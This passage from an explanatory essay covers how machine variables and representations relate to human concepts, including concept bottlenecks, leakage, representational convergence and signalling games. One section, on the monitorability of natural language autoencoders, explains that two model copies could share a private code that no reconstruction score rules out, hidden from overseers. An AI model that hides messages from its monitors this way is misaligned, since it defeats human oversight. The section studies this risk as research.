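The same is true if each latent variable determines the other. If the lamp is on exactly when a switch in the hall is down, Alice's variable could be about the lamp and Bob's about the switch, and each could work out the other's without error. Alice couldn't tell from the observations on which they agree whether Bob's variable is about the lamp or the switch. She would need to know something else about him, such as how he learned to use the variable or what he does with it.

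## When a human word can be attached to a machine variable

Alice could find out whether Bob's variable follows the lamp or the switch by unscrewing the bulb and leaving the switch down. If his variable changes, it follows the lamp. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) uses experiments of this kind to define when a person can give a machine's variable the name of one of her own concepts. A natural latent guarantees only that a translation exists, but to use a name, the person must also be able to predict what the variable will do.

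In their model, causes in the world produce an input, such as a photograph. A machine turns the input into a set of variables, and a person turns the same input into her own concepts, such as the colour and shape of an object. She has names only for these concepts, which needn't match the causes. For example, almost everyone understands "red", but few people understand the biological processes that make an apple look ripe. Communication is possible if she can attach the name of one of her concepts to a machine variable without changing the name's meaning.

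### Turning the knobs

Suppose a person has a knob for each of her concepts and a screen showing the machine's variables. The "size" knob makes the object in the picture larger and changes nothing else. If one number on the screen goes up whenever she turns this knob up, and stays the same when she turns the other knobs, she can call that variable "size".

Formally, a machine variable *M* can take the name of a human concept *H* if

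*M* = μ(*H*, *N*),

where *N* is independent noise and the function μ meets two conditions:

- Separation: as long as *H* stays fixed, changing the other concepts makes no difference to *M*.
- Monotonicity: as *H* increases, the average value of *M* always rises or always falls.

A machine violates separation when its variables mix the person's concepts. Suppose her concepts are redness and size, each on a scale from 0 to 10, and the machine's two variables are redness plus size and redness minus size. An object with redness 4 and size 3 gives 7 and 1. If she raises the size to 5, the variables become 9 and −1, and if she instead raises the redness to 6, they become 9 and 3. The first variable is 9 either way, so neither "redness" nor "size" is a good name for it. The machine has lost no information, since half the sum of its variables is the redness, but neither variable represents redness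 or size alone.

Scrambling violates monotonicity. Both variables below depend only on size, so both meet the separation condition.

| Size of the object | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic variable | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Scrambled variable | 30 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 20 |

Someone turning the knob sees the scrambled variable jump up and down, and can't predict its value for a size she hasn't tried. A variable that never changes would also meet the separation condition, even though it carries no information about size. Researchers call variables that meet this condition disentangled and have often hoped they would be interpretable, but these examples show that a variable can be disentangled without being interpretable.

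Naming is much easier when both conditions hold. For 20 yes-or-no concepts, Marconato and colleagues estimate that learning an arbitrary translation could take up to 2²⁰ (about a million) labelled examples. If the variables were already aligned with the concepts, about 20 adjustments to the variables would be enough.

For most photographs, nobody can directly adjust the underlying factors. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) instead uses labelled examples to match names to variables. For each concept, the method fits a regression on all the machine's variables, with a penalty that favours relying on just one. It then chooses the best one-to-one matching overall. The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts, but this guarantee assumes that the machine has already separated the right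 factors and that they aren't too closely correlated.

A variable can be matched to the right factor and still account for little of that factor's variation. In a test with ten simulated factors and 10,000 labels, a linear method matched every variable of one model correctly, but on average each variable accounted for only 28% of the variation in its factor.

### When "shape" and "size" also reveal position

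One way to make a variable match a human word is to train it on human labels. A concept bottleneck model first estimates properties that people have labelled, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then computes its answer from those estimates. But the estimates often contain information beyond the labelled properties, a problem known as concept leakage.

Marconato and colleagues use the example of sprites, small white figures on a black background. A network learns to estimate each sprite's shape and size from fully labelled pictures. The researchers then freeze it and train a classifier on its estimates to tell whether a sprite is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. If the classifier does better than guessing, the shape and size variables must also contain information about position.

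The same researchers had run a similar test a year earlier in *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022). They kept the sprites near the centre of the picture during training and moved them around afterwards. They scored leakage as twice the distance between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. An ordinary bottleneck scored about 80%, so the classifier was right about 90% of the time on a question that depended only on position. Because position had barely varied, training had never penalised the network for letting it affect the other variables.

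In another of their tests, a network learned to recognise only the digits 4 and 5. Its two variables then helped a classifier tell whether other digits were odd or even, with a leakage score of about 28%. This result is less troubling. A person who rated how much each digit looked like a 4 would probably rate a 9 higher than a 0. Her ratings might also help someone guess which digits were odd, but that wouldn't show that she meant something else by "4".

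Their remedy was a system that recognises unfamiliar pictures and refuses to classify them. Leakage fell to about 2% for the digits and became negligible for the sprites. But they scored each refusal as a random guess, which automatically lowers the measured leakage. When they removed the refusals, leakage was about 30% for the digits and 98% for the sprites. The variables still carried the extra information, and the system avoided the problem by not using them.

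Leakage can occur on familiar inputs too. Suppose a network has to tell cats from dogs using only "has fur" and "has a tail". If it gives "has fur" a value of 0.98 for cats and 0.95 for dogs, anyone reading the values will conclude that both animals have fur, while the next stage of the network can use the difference to tell them apart.

In the 2023 paper, Marconato and colleagues define leakage, Λ, as how much the labelled variables *M* improve the best possible prediction of an answer *Y* that depends only on something else, such as the position *P*. They prove that

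*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ Λ ≤ *I*(*P*; *Y*),

so leakage can't exceed what the position itself reveals about the answer. They also show that variables that meet the separation condition can't leak. But they go on to claim that zero leakage means the variables contain no information about position, and this step uses an inequality in the wrong direction. Suppose the "size" variable reveals whether a sprite is on the left or the right, and the task is to tell whether it is near the top or the bottom. Leakage on this task is zero, yet the variable still reveals something about position. A clean result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a label is accurate.

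### Right answers from the wrong concepts

Without labels for the concepts, a variable may not represent the intended concept. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network that is shown two handwritten digits and must determine whether their sum is odd. The programmers supply the rule for adding the digits, and the network has to learn to read them. It can get every answer right by reading each even digit as 0 and each odd digit as 1, so it would read a 7 as a 1. Similarly, a driving system that is given the traffic laws may confuse pedestrians with red lights, because the car has to stop for both.

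A network that also has to learn the rule can go wrong in more ways. Suppose each training pair is two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. The network could record 1 for odd and 0 for even, then subtract the second number from the first. This gives 0, 0 and 1, which are the right answers. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it gives −1, which isn't a valid answer.

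Bortolotti and colleagues count a concept as correct if its values match the intended ones after some one-to-one relabelling and the learned rule allows for that relabelling. The scrambled size variable could pass this test. This looser standard makes sense for digits, because someone can match the ten values to labelled examples afterwards, but the monotonicity condition is more useful for a quantity with many possible values.

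A few labels can rule out some of these mistakes. In *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026), one labelled image of each digit is enough to identify the right reading when the answers alone can't. But *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) warns that labels can make a model's concepts accurate while the rule it applies to them is still wrong.

### Trusting and correcting a label

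Suppose the bank replaces SmartCredit with a bottleneck whose variables are labelled "income" and "late payments". The bank tells Lucie that her neighbourhood had no effect on her score, because no variable has that label. This may be false if the income variable leaks information about where she lives, and she can't discover the mistake from the labels.

The labels may also make her more willing to accept the verdict. In user studies reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), people who saw concept explanations agreed with a model more often than people who didn't. They still used some judgment, since those with an accurate model agreed with it more than those with an inaccurate one.

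A main attraction of bottleneck models is that a person can correct a wrong estimate and get a better answer. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, tested this with photographs of 200 bird species. Each model estimated 50 labelled properties and had some unlabelled variables. The researchers corrected the properties one at a time, in 512 random orders. Even in models trained to do well once all 50 were correct, 91.2% of these sequences included a point where predictions were worse on average than with no corrections. The damage was usually small, and a new training method that penalises harmful steps reduced the figure to 51.4%. Still, someone who checks only three or four properties can't assume that her corrections will improve the predictions.

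If correcting a variable's value makes the model's answer worse, the variable's label may still be right. For example, a model may often miss the hooked beaks of a certain species, and its final stage may have learned to compensate. Correcting only the beak variable will then disrupt that compensation, even though the variable did estimate, unreliably, whether the beak was hooked.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a test that supplies the true values of all the concepts at once, rather than correcting only some of them. Accuracy should rise if a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean. It rose for three kinds of model but fell sharply for a kind that gets its concepts without human labels. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the experimenters had to give that model averages from training images instead of true values. Low leakage scores can also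 be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero because it computes its answer from the image rather than from its concepts.

Some leakage may be useful because people's lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, as Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) points out in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. With only 22 labelled properties, a bottleneck with little leakage identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unlabelled variables identified 73.3%. The second model estimated the labelled properties almost as accurately as the first and mostly gave weight to the same ones.

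This is a good defence of unlabelled variables, which make an explanation incomplete but don't change what "hooked beak" stands for. It is less persuasive when the labelled variable itself contains the extra information. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes that leakage is benign if the representation keeps the information that the labels lack, and stores its information about each concept in the part that a correction changes. Verghese and colleagues prove that corrections can do arbitrarily great harm even when these conditions very nearly hold. Espinosa Zarlenga had already accepted that no property of the concepts alone can guarantee useful corrections, because the final stage also has to use them properly.

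### Whose concepts, and which ones

Marconato and colleagues argue that whether a variable is interpretable depends on the person interpreting it. A doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which means nothing to most patients. Yet concept labels usually come from existing collections or crowd-workers, and more recently from other models. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) finds that most work using labels from vision-language models doesn't focus on the quality of the concepts. If none of a person's own concepts fits a variable, she may need a new word for it.

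*Concept frustration* (2026) reports that a concept missing from the human vocabulary can make a model's labelled concepts less accurate and harder to interpret, and that adding the missing concept reorganises how the model represents the others.

Some concepts depend on each other, so turning one knob can turn another. Heating a piece of metal also changes its colour, for example, so turning the "temperature" knob also turns the "colour" knob. This needn't violate separation, because the machine's colour variable may still depend only on the colour. To check, the person would have to change the temperature while holding the colour fixed, perhaps by painting the metal. The machine may also have its own model of how its variables affect each other. If raising its temperature variable has no effect on its colour variable, it will make the wrong prediction about heated metal, even though each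 variable follows the right property in every picture. Marconato and colleagues conclude that the name doesn't transfer successfully in such a case.

Categories such as shape have no natural order, so monotonicity doesn't apply to them. For these, and for concepts that a machine represents with several variables, Marconato and colleagues require instead that the transformation be reversible and that a person be able to follow it. Only a user study could establish which transformations people can follow.

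Even where both conditions clearly apply, meeting them is different from sharing a meaning. If a machine consistently overestimates the size of red objects, its variable depends on redness as well as size and fails the separation condition. But one could also say that the variable represents size and is sometimes wrong, just as people overestimate the size of the moon when it is near the horizon. Harding's requirement that a representation can be mistaken favours this second description. Marconato and colleagues accept that approximate alignment is often good enough for communication. That makes the problem less pressing in practice, but it doesn't determine which departures from exact alignment are errors and which are differences in meaning.

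The model also leaves out words that people use by deference, relying on experts to settle what they refer to. Putnam, for example, used the words "elm" and "beech" but couldn't tell the trees apart. If turning a knob had changed a pictured elm into a beech, he would have applied the same concepts to both pictures, so he couldn't have attached the two words to different variables. He would have needed a botanist to label the pictures, and the variable's name would then have depended on her concept rather than his.

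## How closely learned concepts match human concepts

Many networks have no variable that corresponds to a single human word. Researchers can still compare two networks, or a network and a person, by checking whether they treat the same things as similar. This works even when their internal units are completely different.

### Comparing three items

People find pasta more like noodles than like roses (an example from Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025, *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*). Suppose two small networks represent each of these three things as a pair of numbers.

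| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | (5, 0) | (3, 4) |
| Noodles | (10, 5) | (2, 11) |
| Roses | (0, 5) | (−4, 3) |

Networks A and B represent pasta, noodles and roses with different numbers but have the same similarity structure. A common measure of similarity is the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results. For pasta and noodles, network A gives 5 × 10 + 0 × 5 = 50, and network B gives 3 × 2 + 4 × 11 = 50. Both give 0 for pasta and roses, and 25 for noodles and roses. The dot products match because B's vectors are A's rotated by about 53 degrees.

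Psychologists often show people three things and ask which is the odd one out. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a way to get a network's answer by finding the two items whose representations have the largest dot product and choosing the third. By this method, both networks choose roses.

Suppose a third network, C, gives similarity scores of 50 for pasta and noodles, 40 for pasta and roses, and 45 for noodles and roses. Roses are still the odd one out, and each item has the same nearest neighbour as in A, but in C all three items are almost equally similar. Whether C matches A depends on whether we compare nearest neighbours or similarity scores, and much of the recent dispute about real networks is about which of these to compare.

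### The convergence hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Pictures and text both come from the same world, so networks that learn a lot from either should end up with a similar structure. The paper predicts that larger networks will converge more, partly because few representations work well for many tasks.

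They support this with a proof about an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together. Apart from a constant, the best dot product for observations *a* and *b* is

log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))],

which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one description, these probabilities would be the same for pictures and descriptions, and so would the similarities that networks learned from them. Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so neatly. As Huh and colleagues acknowledge, it is hard to see how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

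The evidence supports a weaker claim than the hypothesis. Among 78 vision models, the ones that could do more tasks had more similar representations. The researchers also gave captions to language models and the matching pictures to vision models, then counted how many of an item's ten nearest neighbours the two kinds of model had in common. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1, or fewer than two neighbours in ten. That is far from complete agreement, but well above the 0.01 or so (10/1,023) that two unrelated models would score with 1,024 items. More detailed captions raised the score.

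Earlier work concentrated on small, orderly sets of concepts. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the relations between colour words in models trained on text resembled the relations people perceive between the colours. Patel and Pavlick's experiments covered directions as well as colours. Such sets are probably among the easiest to learn from text.

### Correcting for chance

Larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. First, measures that use all the similarities between test items at once, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), give unrelated networks a positive score, which grows with the number of units relative to the number of test items. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and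 report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances to match by luck.

To measure this luck, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the items, so that a picture of a dog might be paired with a caption about a bridge. They do this many times and find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. They then convert the real score *s* to

max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)).

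A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. When the score is the best match across layers, they search all the layers again after each shuffle, so the threshold also accounts for choosing the best layer.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA scores and the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. These correlations measure how steadily agreement rises with capability, and agreement can rise steadily while remaining low. The models increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours but not about how far apart the neighbours were, much like networks A and C. The researchers therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on shared neighbourhoods.

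*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that counting shared neighbours uses only the order of the similarities, whereas CKA uses their sizes. The difference between neighbourhoods and overall arrangement may therefore not be the important one. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, explain conflicting results by placing the different criteria for a match in a single mathematical ordering. If they are right, we can't say whether models converge without first specifying what counts as a match.

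Training may make language models less alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA similarity score of 0.864 for models with random weights and 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared design. This seriously weakens high CKA scores as evidence of shared concepts. It matters less for evidence that vision and language models share nearest neighbours, because an untrained model has no way of connecting a picture with its caption.

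### Translation without paired examples

If two models have similar structures, it should be possible to use one to interpret the other. Jha, Zhang and colleagues tried this in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) with embedding models, which turn passages of text into vectors so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They trained a translator on a million vectors from each of two models, using different passages for each model, so the training data never included two vectors for the same text.

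The translator converts vectors from both models into a common space and then into either model's space. The researchers train a second network to distinguish translated vectors from the target model's real ones, while training the translator to make the two indistinguishable. Training also requires that translating a vector into the other model's space and back returns roughly the original, and that translation preserves the similarities between passages. When the researchers removed any of these requirements, the translator they tested stopped working.

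They then translated vectors for new passages and checked whether the closest of 8,192 vectors from the target model was the one for the same passage. For models built on different base networks, the closest vector was the correct one in 82% to 100% of cases, compared with almost none without translation. The toy case shows how this is possible. The similarities between pasta, noodles and roses are 50, 0 and 25, so even without labels, there is only one way to match A's items to B's that preserves all three similarities. If pasta and noodles were equally similar to roses, nobody could tell from these similarities which was which.

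The results were much less consistent on unfamiliar material. For medical records, accuracy between models with different base networks ranged from 1% to 60%. When one of the models was CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts. The results are still stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because a translator that had found the wrong correspondence would have failed the test. But all the models learned from human-written text, so the results show how similar the models are to each other, not to people.

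### Comparing people with models

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave the odd-one-out task to GPT-3.5, using descriptions of objects, and to Gemini Pro Vision, using pictures. They collected about 4.7 million choices from each model, covering 1,854 objects, to compare with a similar number that people had already made. From each set of choices, they derived 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related", that could predict those choices.

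People and both models had dimensions for animals, food and technology. The models lacked some of the people's dimensions, including "red", "white" and "tubular", but had some narrower categories, such as headwear and livestock. The dimensions predicted 64% of people's choices and 57% of GPT-3.5's, compared with 33% for guessing, but these figures measure only how well each set of dimensions summarises that party's own choices.

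A model's choices can match people's judgements better than its internal vectors do. Du and colleagues compared the two in a pair of models whose internal vectors they could inspect. For Qwen2-VL, which accepts images, the similarities implied by the model's choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while the similarities between its internal vectors had a correlation of only 0.42. For Llama 3.1, which reads only text, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49.

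*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) compared the same human choices with those of VGG-16, an older network trained to classify photographs. Most of the people's dimensions concerned what a thing is, such as food, while the network relied more on how things look, such as being round or green. The network overemphasised appearance, which language models had seemed to neglect. This difference probably comes partly from what each system learns from, but that can't fully explain it, because Gemini was given pictures and still lacked several dimensions for colour and shape.

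Xu and colleagues studied words instead of objects, asking four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, such as how exciting a word is, how much people experience the thing by smell, and how much they experience it through actions of the foot or leg. The human ratings came from two published collections. Because people also disagree with each other, the researchers compared each model's agreement with individual people to the agreement between pairs of people. For each model, the table gives the number of scales on which they found no evidence that it agreed with people less than people agreed with each other.

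| Kind of scale | Number of scales | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to senses or movement | 7 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 was trained partly on images, unlike GPT-3.5. Its advantage was largest on the scales most closely related to sight, so the images may have helped, though the models also differed in other ways. All four models are now old, so the table is less useful as a measure of current models than as evidence that sensory and motor concepts are harder to learn from text.

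The good results for the other scales also need some caution, because the instructions shown in the paper ask how arousing "human beings think each word is". A model could answer well by knowing about people's concepts without organising its own in the same way. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) instead had 21 models list the properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between people and models. It also cites evidence that models can approximate people's emotional and sensory ratings, so a test that supplies the scales may overstate how similar the concepts are.

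*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that representations from models trained only to predict text could predict people's judgements and corresponded to patterns of brain activity. This is compatible with Xu's results, because a model can represent football as similar to rugby without representing what it is like to kick a ball.

### Similar predictions from dissimilar representations

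If two models make nearly the same predictions, one might expect their representations to be similar as well. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that this doesn't follow. Their result covers models, including many language models and classifiers, that give an answer *y* to an input *x* the probability

P(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*′)),

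where *f*(*x*) is the model's vector for the input, *g*(*y*) is its vector for the answer, and the sum runs over all possible answers *y*′. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their inputs and answers are varied enough, each model's input vectors are a reversible linear transformation of the other's. The rotation that connects networks A and B is one example.

Nearly equal probabilities guarantee much less. Suppose two models classify a photograph of a truck:

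| | Truck | Automobile | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.998 | 0.0019 | 0.0001 |
| Second model | 0.998 | 0.0001 | 0.0019 |

The predictions differ by only about 0.005 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure. But the first model gives "automobile" 19 times the probability of "horse", and the second does the reverse. In the formula, this ratio depends on where the photograph's vector lies relative to the two answers, so the first model must place the truck closer to automobiles and the second closer to horses.

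The proof rearranges the answers in this way and then lengthens their vectors, so both models assign more and more probability to the same answer. In a simulation, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the length grew from 3 to 18. The average correlation between the two models' representations never rose above 0.001.

Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in networks trained on real photographs. One network placed trucks between automobiles and ships, and another placed them between automobiles and horses. The two did about equally well, but their predictions were not nearly identical, with a divergence of about 1.1. The networks also represented each photograph with only two numbers, which left little room to put every category near all the categories it resembles.

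In other experiments, with artificial data, wider networks had more similar predictions and representations. This gives some support to Huh and colleagues' idea that larger models converge, but the convergence must come from how networks learn, since good predictions don't require it. A model's most likely answers alone don't show whether it treats trucks as more like cars or more like horses. Under this result, as under the theorem about translating latent variables, exact agreement in predictions is far more informative than close agreement.

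### What a match shows about reference

States can match perfectly in structure and still be about different things. A network that represents how closely three towns are linked could also produce the similarities 50, 0 and 25, but its states would be about towns, not pasta. Putnam made the same point about a whole language with his permutation argument.

The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide which items correspond, by giving two models the same caption or asking a model and a person about the same word. Jha's translator learns without such pairs, but the researchers still needed to know which vectors came from the same passage to check its translations.

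A second difficulty remains even when the items correspond. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of this kind can't solve the disjunction problem. For example, SmartCredit's "high risk" could mean "likely to default" or "likely to default or has just moved house", and two models could agree equally well on either reading. The paper suggests that a stronger version of the convergence hypothesis may require examining how representations work in a task. This is close to Harding's requirement that a network use the information its states carry.

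A close match between a model's concepts and people's is unlikely to be a coincidence. The best explanation is usually that the model learned from the same world, or from what people wrote about it. For an externalist, the match is evidence of the history that could give the model's states the same reference as human words.

A person and a model can refer to the same things even if their concepts match poorly. Someone born without a sense of smell can use "rose" to refer to roses, and GPT-3.5's poor ratings for smell don't show that its word "rose" refers to anything else. The mismatch matters more for understanding. If someone asks a model which of two suitcases will be easier to carry upstairs, both may be referring to the same suitcases and stairs, but the model may still give bad advice because it has learned too little about carrying things.

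## Communicating without a shared language

A person and a language model start with thousands of words in common, because the model learned them from what people wrote. Philosophers and computer scientists have also studied cases where the two sides start with no shared words, such as a traveller in a foreign city or a biologist listening to whales.

### Signalling games

In 1969 David Lewis described a game in which signals have no meaning at the start. *Signals* (Skyrms, 2008) sets out the rules. The sender sees which state the world is in and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Each state has one right act, and both players win if the receiver chooses it.

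Suppose a coin is equally likely to be in the left or the right box. The sender knows where it is and raises a red or a blue flag, and the receiver opens one box. Each player has four strategies, which makes 16 pairs of strategies. The table shows how often the receiver finds the coin under each pair.

| | Red: open left. Blue: open right | Red: open right. Blue: open left | Always open left | Always open right |
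|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red for left, blue for right | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Blue for left, red for right | 0% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Always red | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always blue | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Two pairs of strategies always succeed, and Lewis called these signalling systems. Nothing about the flags makes either system better, since swapping the two colours in both players' strategies turns one system into the other and they win just as often. The players only have to end up using the same one.

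In the two pairs that always fail, anyone who knows the sender's strategy can tell from the flag exactly where the coin is, but the receiver uses the flag wrongly every time.

Players can reach a signalling system without planning to. In one model of learning, the sender has an urn of balls for each box and the receiver has an urn for each flag. Each draws a ball to decide what to do, and after a success adds another ball of the same kind. Which system they reach depends on early luck, but Skyrms cites a proof that in this simplest game they reach one with probability 1.

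With three boxes and three flags, players can get stuck. The sender might raise red for both the left and the middle box, and blue or green for the right one. The receiver might open the left box for red and the right box for the other colours. They find the coin two-thirds of the time, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

### From six codes to one

Learning is easier if one party's code is already fixed. Suppose the sender says "ba" for the middle box, "du" for the right and "ki" for the left. This is one of 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible codes that give each of the three boxes its own word. The receiver doesn't know which code the sender uses, but she can see whether the box she opens contains the coin.

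| Word | Box she opens | Coin inside? | Codes still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ba" | Left | No | 4 |
| "du" | Left | No | 2 |
| "ba" | Middle | Yes | 1 |

If the coin was in each box equally often and she never saw inside, she could listen for years without learning which of the six codes was being used. If the coin was usually in the left box, the most common word would give her a clue even without feedback.

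She can't tell from the code whether "ba" means "the coin is in the middle box" or "open the middle box". Both players want her to find the coin, so the two readings lead to the same choice every time.

People and language models can develop such codes together. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), they played a similar game with artificial languages. Reliable vocabularies emerged in every pairing, and the vocabularies of mixed pairs were more like people's than like models'. This is more encouraging than the results with baskets and tangrams, although a model trained on human text starts the game with a lot of human background.

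A code that works for its two players can mislead a third party. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* treats the two copies of a model in these systems as players in a game like Lewis's. One copy describes an activation, and the other rebuilds the activation from that description. The paper proves that no reconstruction score, however high, can rule out a private code between them.

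In the paper's tests on two models, the main problem was that descriptions left out details needed to rule out similar alternatives, rather than that they used private codes. A language model judge read the descriptions and tried to tell a true account of a conversation from versions with one or two claims altered. On a scale where 0% is the score with shuffled descriptions and 100% is perfect, the judge scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. It scored 92% to 100% when it read the conversations themselves. The descriptions probably lack these details because training rewards them for helping to rebuild one activation, but never for ruling out similar alternatives.

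### A goal and a way to check it

In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, Juba and Sudan (2007) ask whether Bob, on Earth, could learn anything from Alice, an extraterrestrial with whom he shares no language. In *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*, Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) extend the earlier answer from computational problems to goals of any kind.

In their model, a user has a goal and a server may be able to help. A referee watches what happens in the world and decides whether the user has succeeded. For example, when a computer has to print a document on a printer that uses an unfamiliar format, the computer is the user, the printer is the server, and the referee checks the printed pages. The model therefore defines success without assuming that the messages have any particular meaning.

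The user can learn to work with any server in a given class under these conditions:

- Each server is helpful, which means that some way of talking to it would achieve the goal.
- The user's feedback is safe. If she is failing, she keeps getting signs of failure.
- The feedback is also viable. With a suitable way of talking to the server, the signs of failure eventually stop.

A gauge that always reads "failure" is safe and one that always reads "success" is viable, but neither is useful. If feedback is both safe and viable, the user can work through a list of all possible strategies, dropping each one when she gets a sign of failure. Because the list includes a strategy that works, she fails only a finite number of times.

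In *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, Sudan gives the example of a tourist who asks for directions in a language he doesn't know. He can try one interpretation after another, as long as he recognises his destination when he gets there. If he couldn't recognise it, he would never discover that he had misunderstood the directions. Lucie's bank partly shares this problem, because it never finds out whether the applicants it turned down would have repaid.

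Goldreich and colleagues prove that this kind of feedback is necessary for goals the user has to achieve only once. It isn't always necessary for an endless series of tasks in which a few failures don't matter.

### Which questions Alice can answer

In the original problem, Bob has limited computing time and wants Alice to answer yes-or-no questions that are too hard for him. Since he can't see whether an answer is right, he has to get his feedback from the conversation.

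Juba and Sudan show that he can do this for problems in a class called PSPACE, if Alice is helpful and powerful enough. A computer can solve these problems using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, though it may take an extremely long time. One example is deciding whether a player can force a win from a given Othello position on a board of any size.

The proof uses an earlier discovery about this class, that a weak checker can verify an answer from a powerful party it doesn't trust if it asks a series of partly random questions. Bob guesses an interpretation of Alice's language, questions her through it, and checks whether her replies form a proof. If they don't, he tries another interpretation. A wrong interpretation can waste his time, but he will almost never accept a false answer, even if Alice is dishonest.

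For problems outside PSPACE, whatever method Bob uses, some Alice could help somebody else but not him. For example, an Alice who knew which computer programs run forever could tell a friend who spoke her language and trusted her. Bob has no general way to check what she says, so he can't find out which interpretation of her messages is right.

Even within PSPACE, the search can be impractically slow. If Alice ignores every message that doesn't begin with a 40-bit password, Bob may have to try all 2⁴⁰ passwords, about a trillion, and each extra bit doubles the number. Juba and Sudan prove that no method that works for every helpful Alice can avoid this exponential growth in running time, unless Bob could have solved the problems quickly without her.

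Their later paper, *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs* (2010), reduces the cost by assuming some shared expectations. The server has a probability distribution *Q* over the ways of talking that it is meant to handle, and the user has her own distribution *P* over the same possibilities. Their agreement is

α = Σ min(*P*(*u*), *Q*(*u*)),

where the sum runs over every way of talking *u*. If the server is designed equally for two protocols, and the user gives one of them a probability of 0.1 and the other none, α is 0.1. The time she needs is polynomial in *T*/α, where *T* is the average time the server takes with the users it is meant for. This is a great improvement when α is not tiny, but she still has to guess what the other party would find natural. That should be much easier with a model trained on human writing than with an extraterrestrial.

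### Success without the right words

Juba and Sudan say that Bob's success does not show that he has learned Alice's language. Two speakers could swap "left" with "right" and "clockwise" with "anticlockwise" and still have a conversation that makes perfect sense to both. Sudan adds that the tourist will never learn words that don't come up when people give directions, but he doesn't count this as a failure of communication.

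Goldreich and colleagues go further and equate the meaning of communication with what it achieves. They cite Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a builder who calls out "slab!" and whose assistant brings one. As an account of reference, this seems to count too much as understanding. Suppose the tourist takes a word to mean "left" when it means "towards the sea". On the way to the station the sea is on his left, so he arrives. On the way back it is on his right, so he turns inland. It is more natural to say that he misunderstood the word all along than that he understood it on the way there.

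More varied goals would expose more mistakes of this kind, but they wouldn't distinguish between interpretations that lead to the same actions in every situation, as the two readings of "ba" do.

### Translation without paired texts

Someone who overhears a conversation may have no goal to test and no way to ask questions. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) examine when such a listener could still translate what they hear, such as the calls of sperm whales.

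They define a correct translation as the one that a mermaid fluent in both English and whale would give. Their theory assumes that:

- the mermaid's way of translating is among the candidates under consideration,
- different whale texts always have different translations, and
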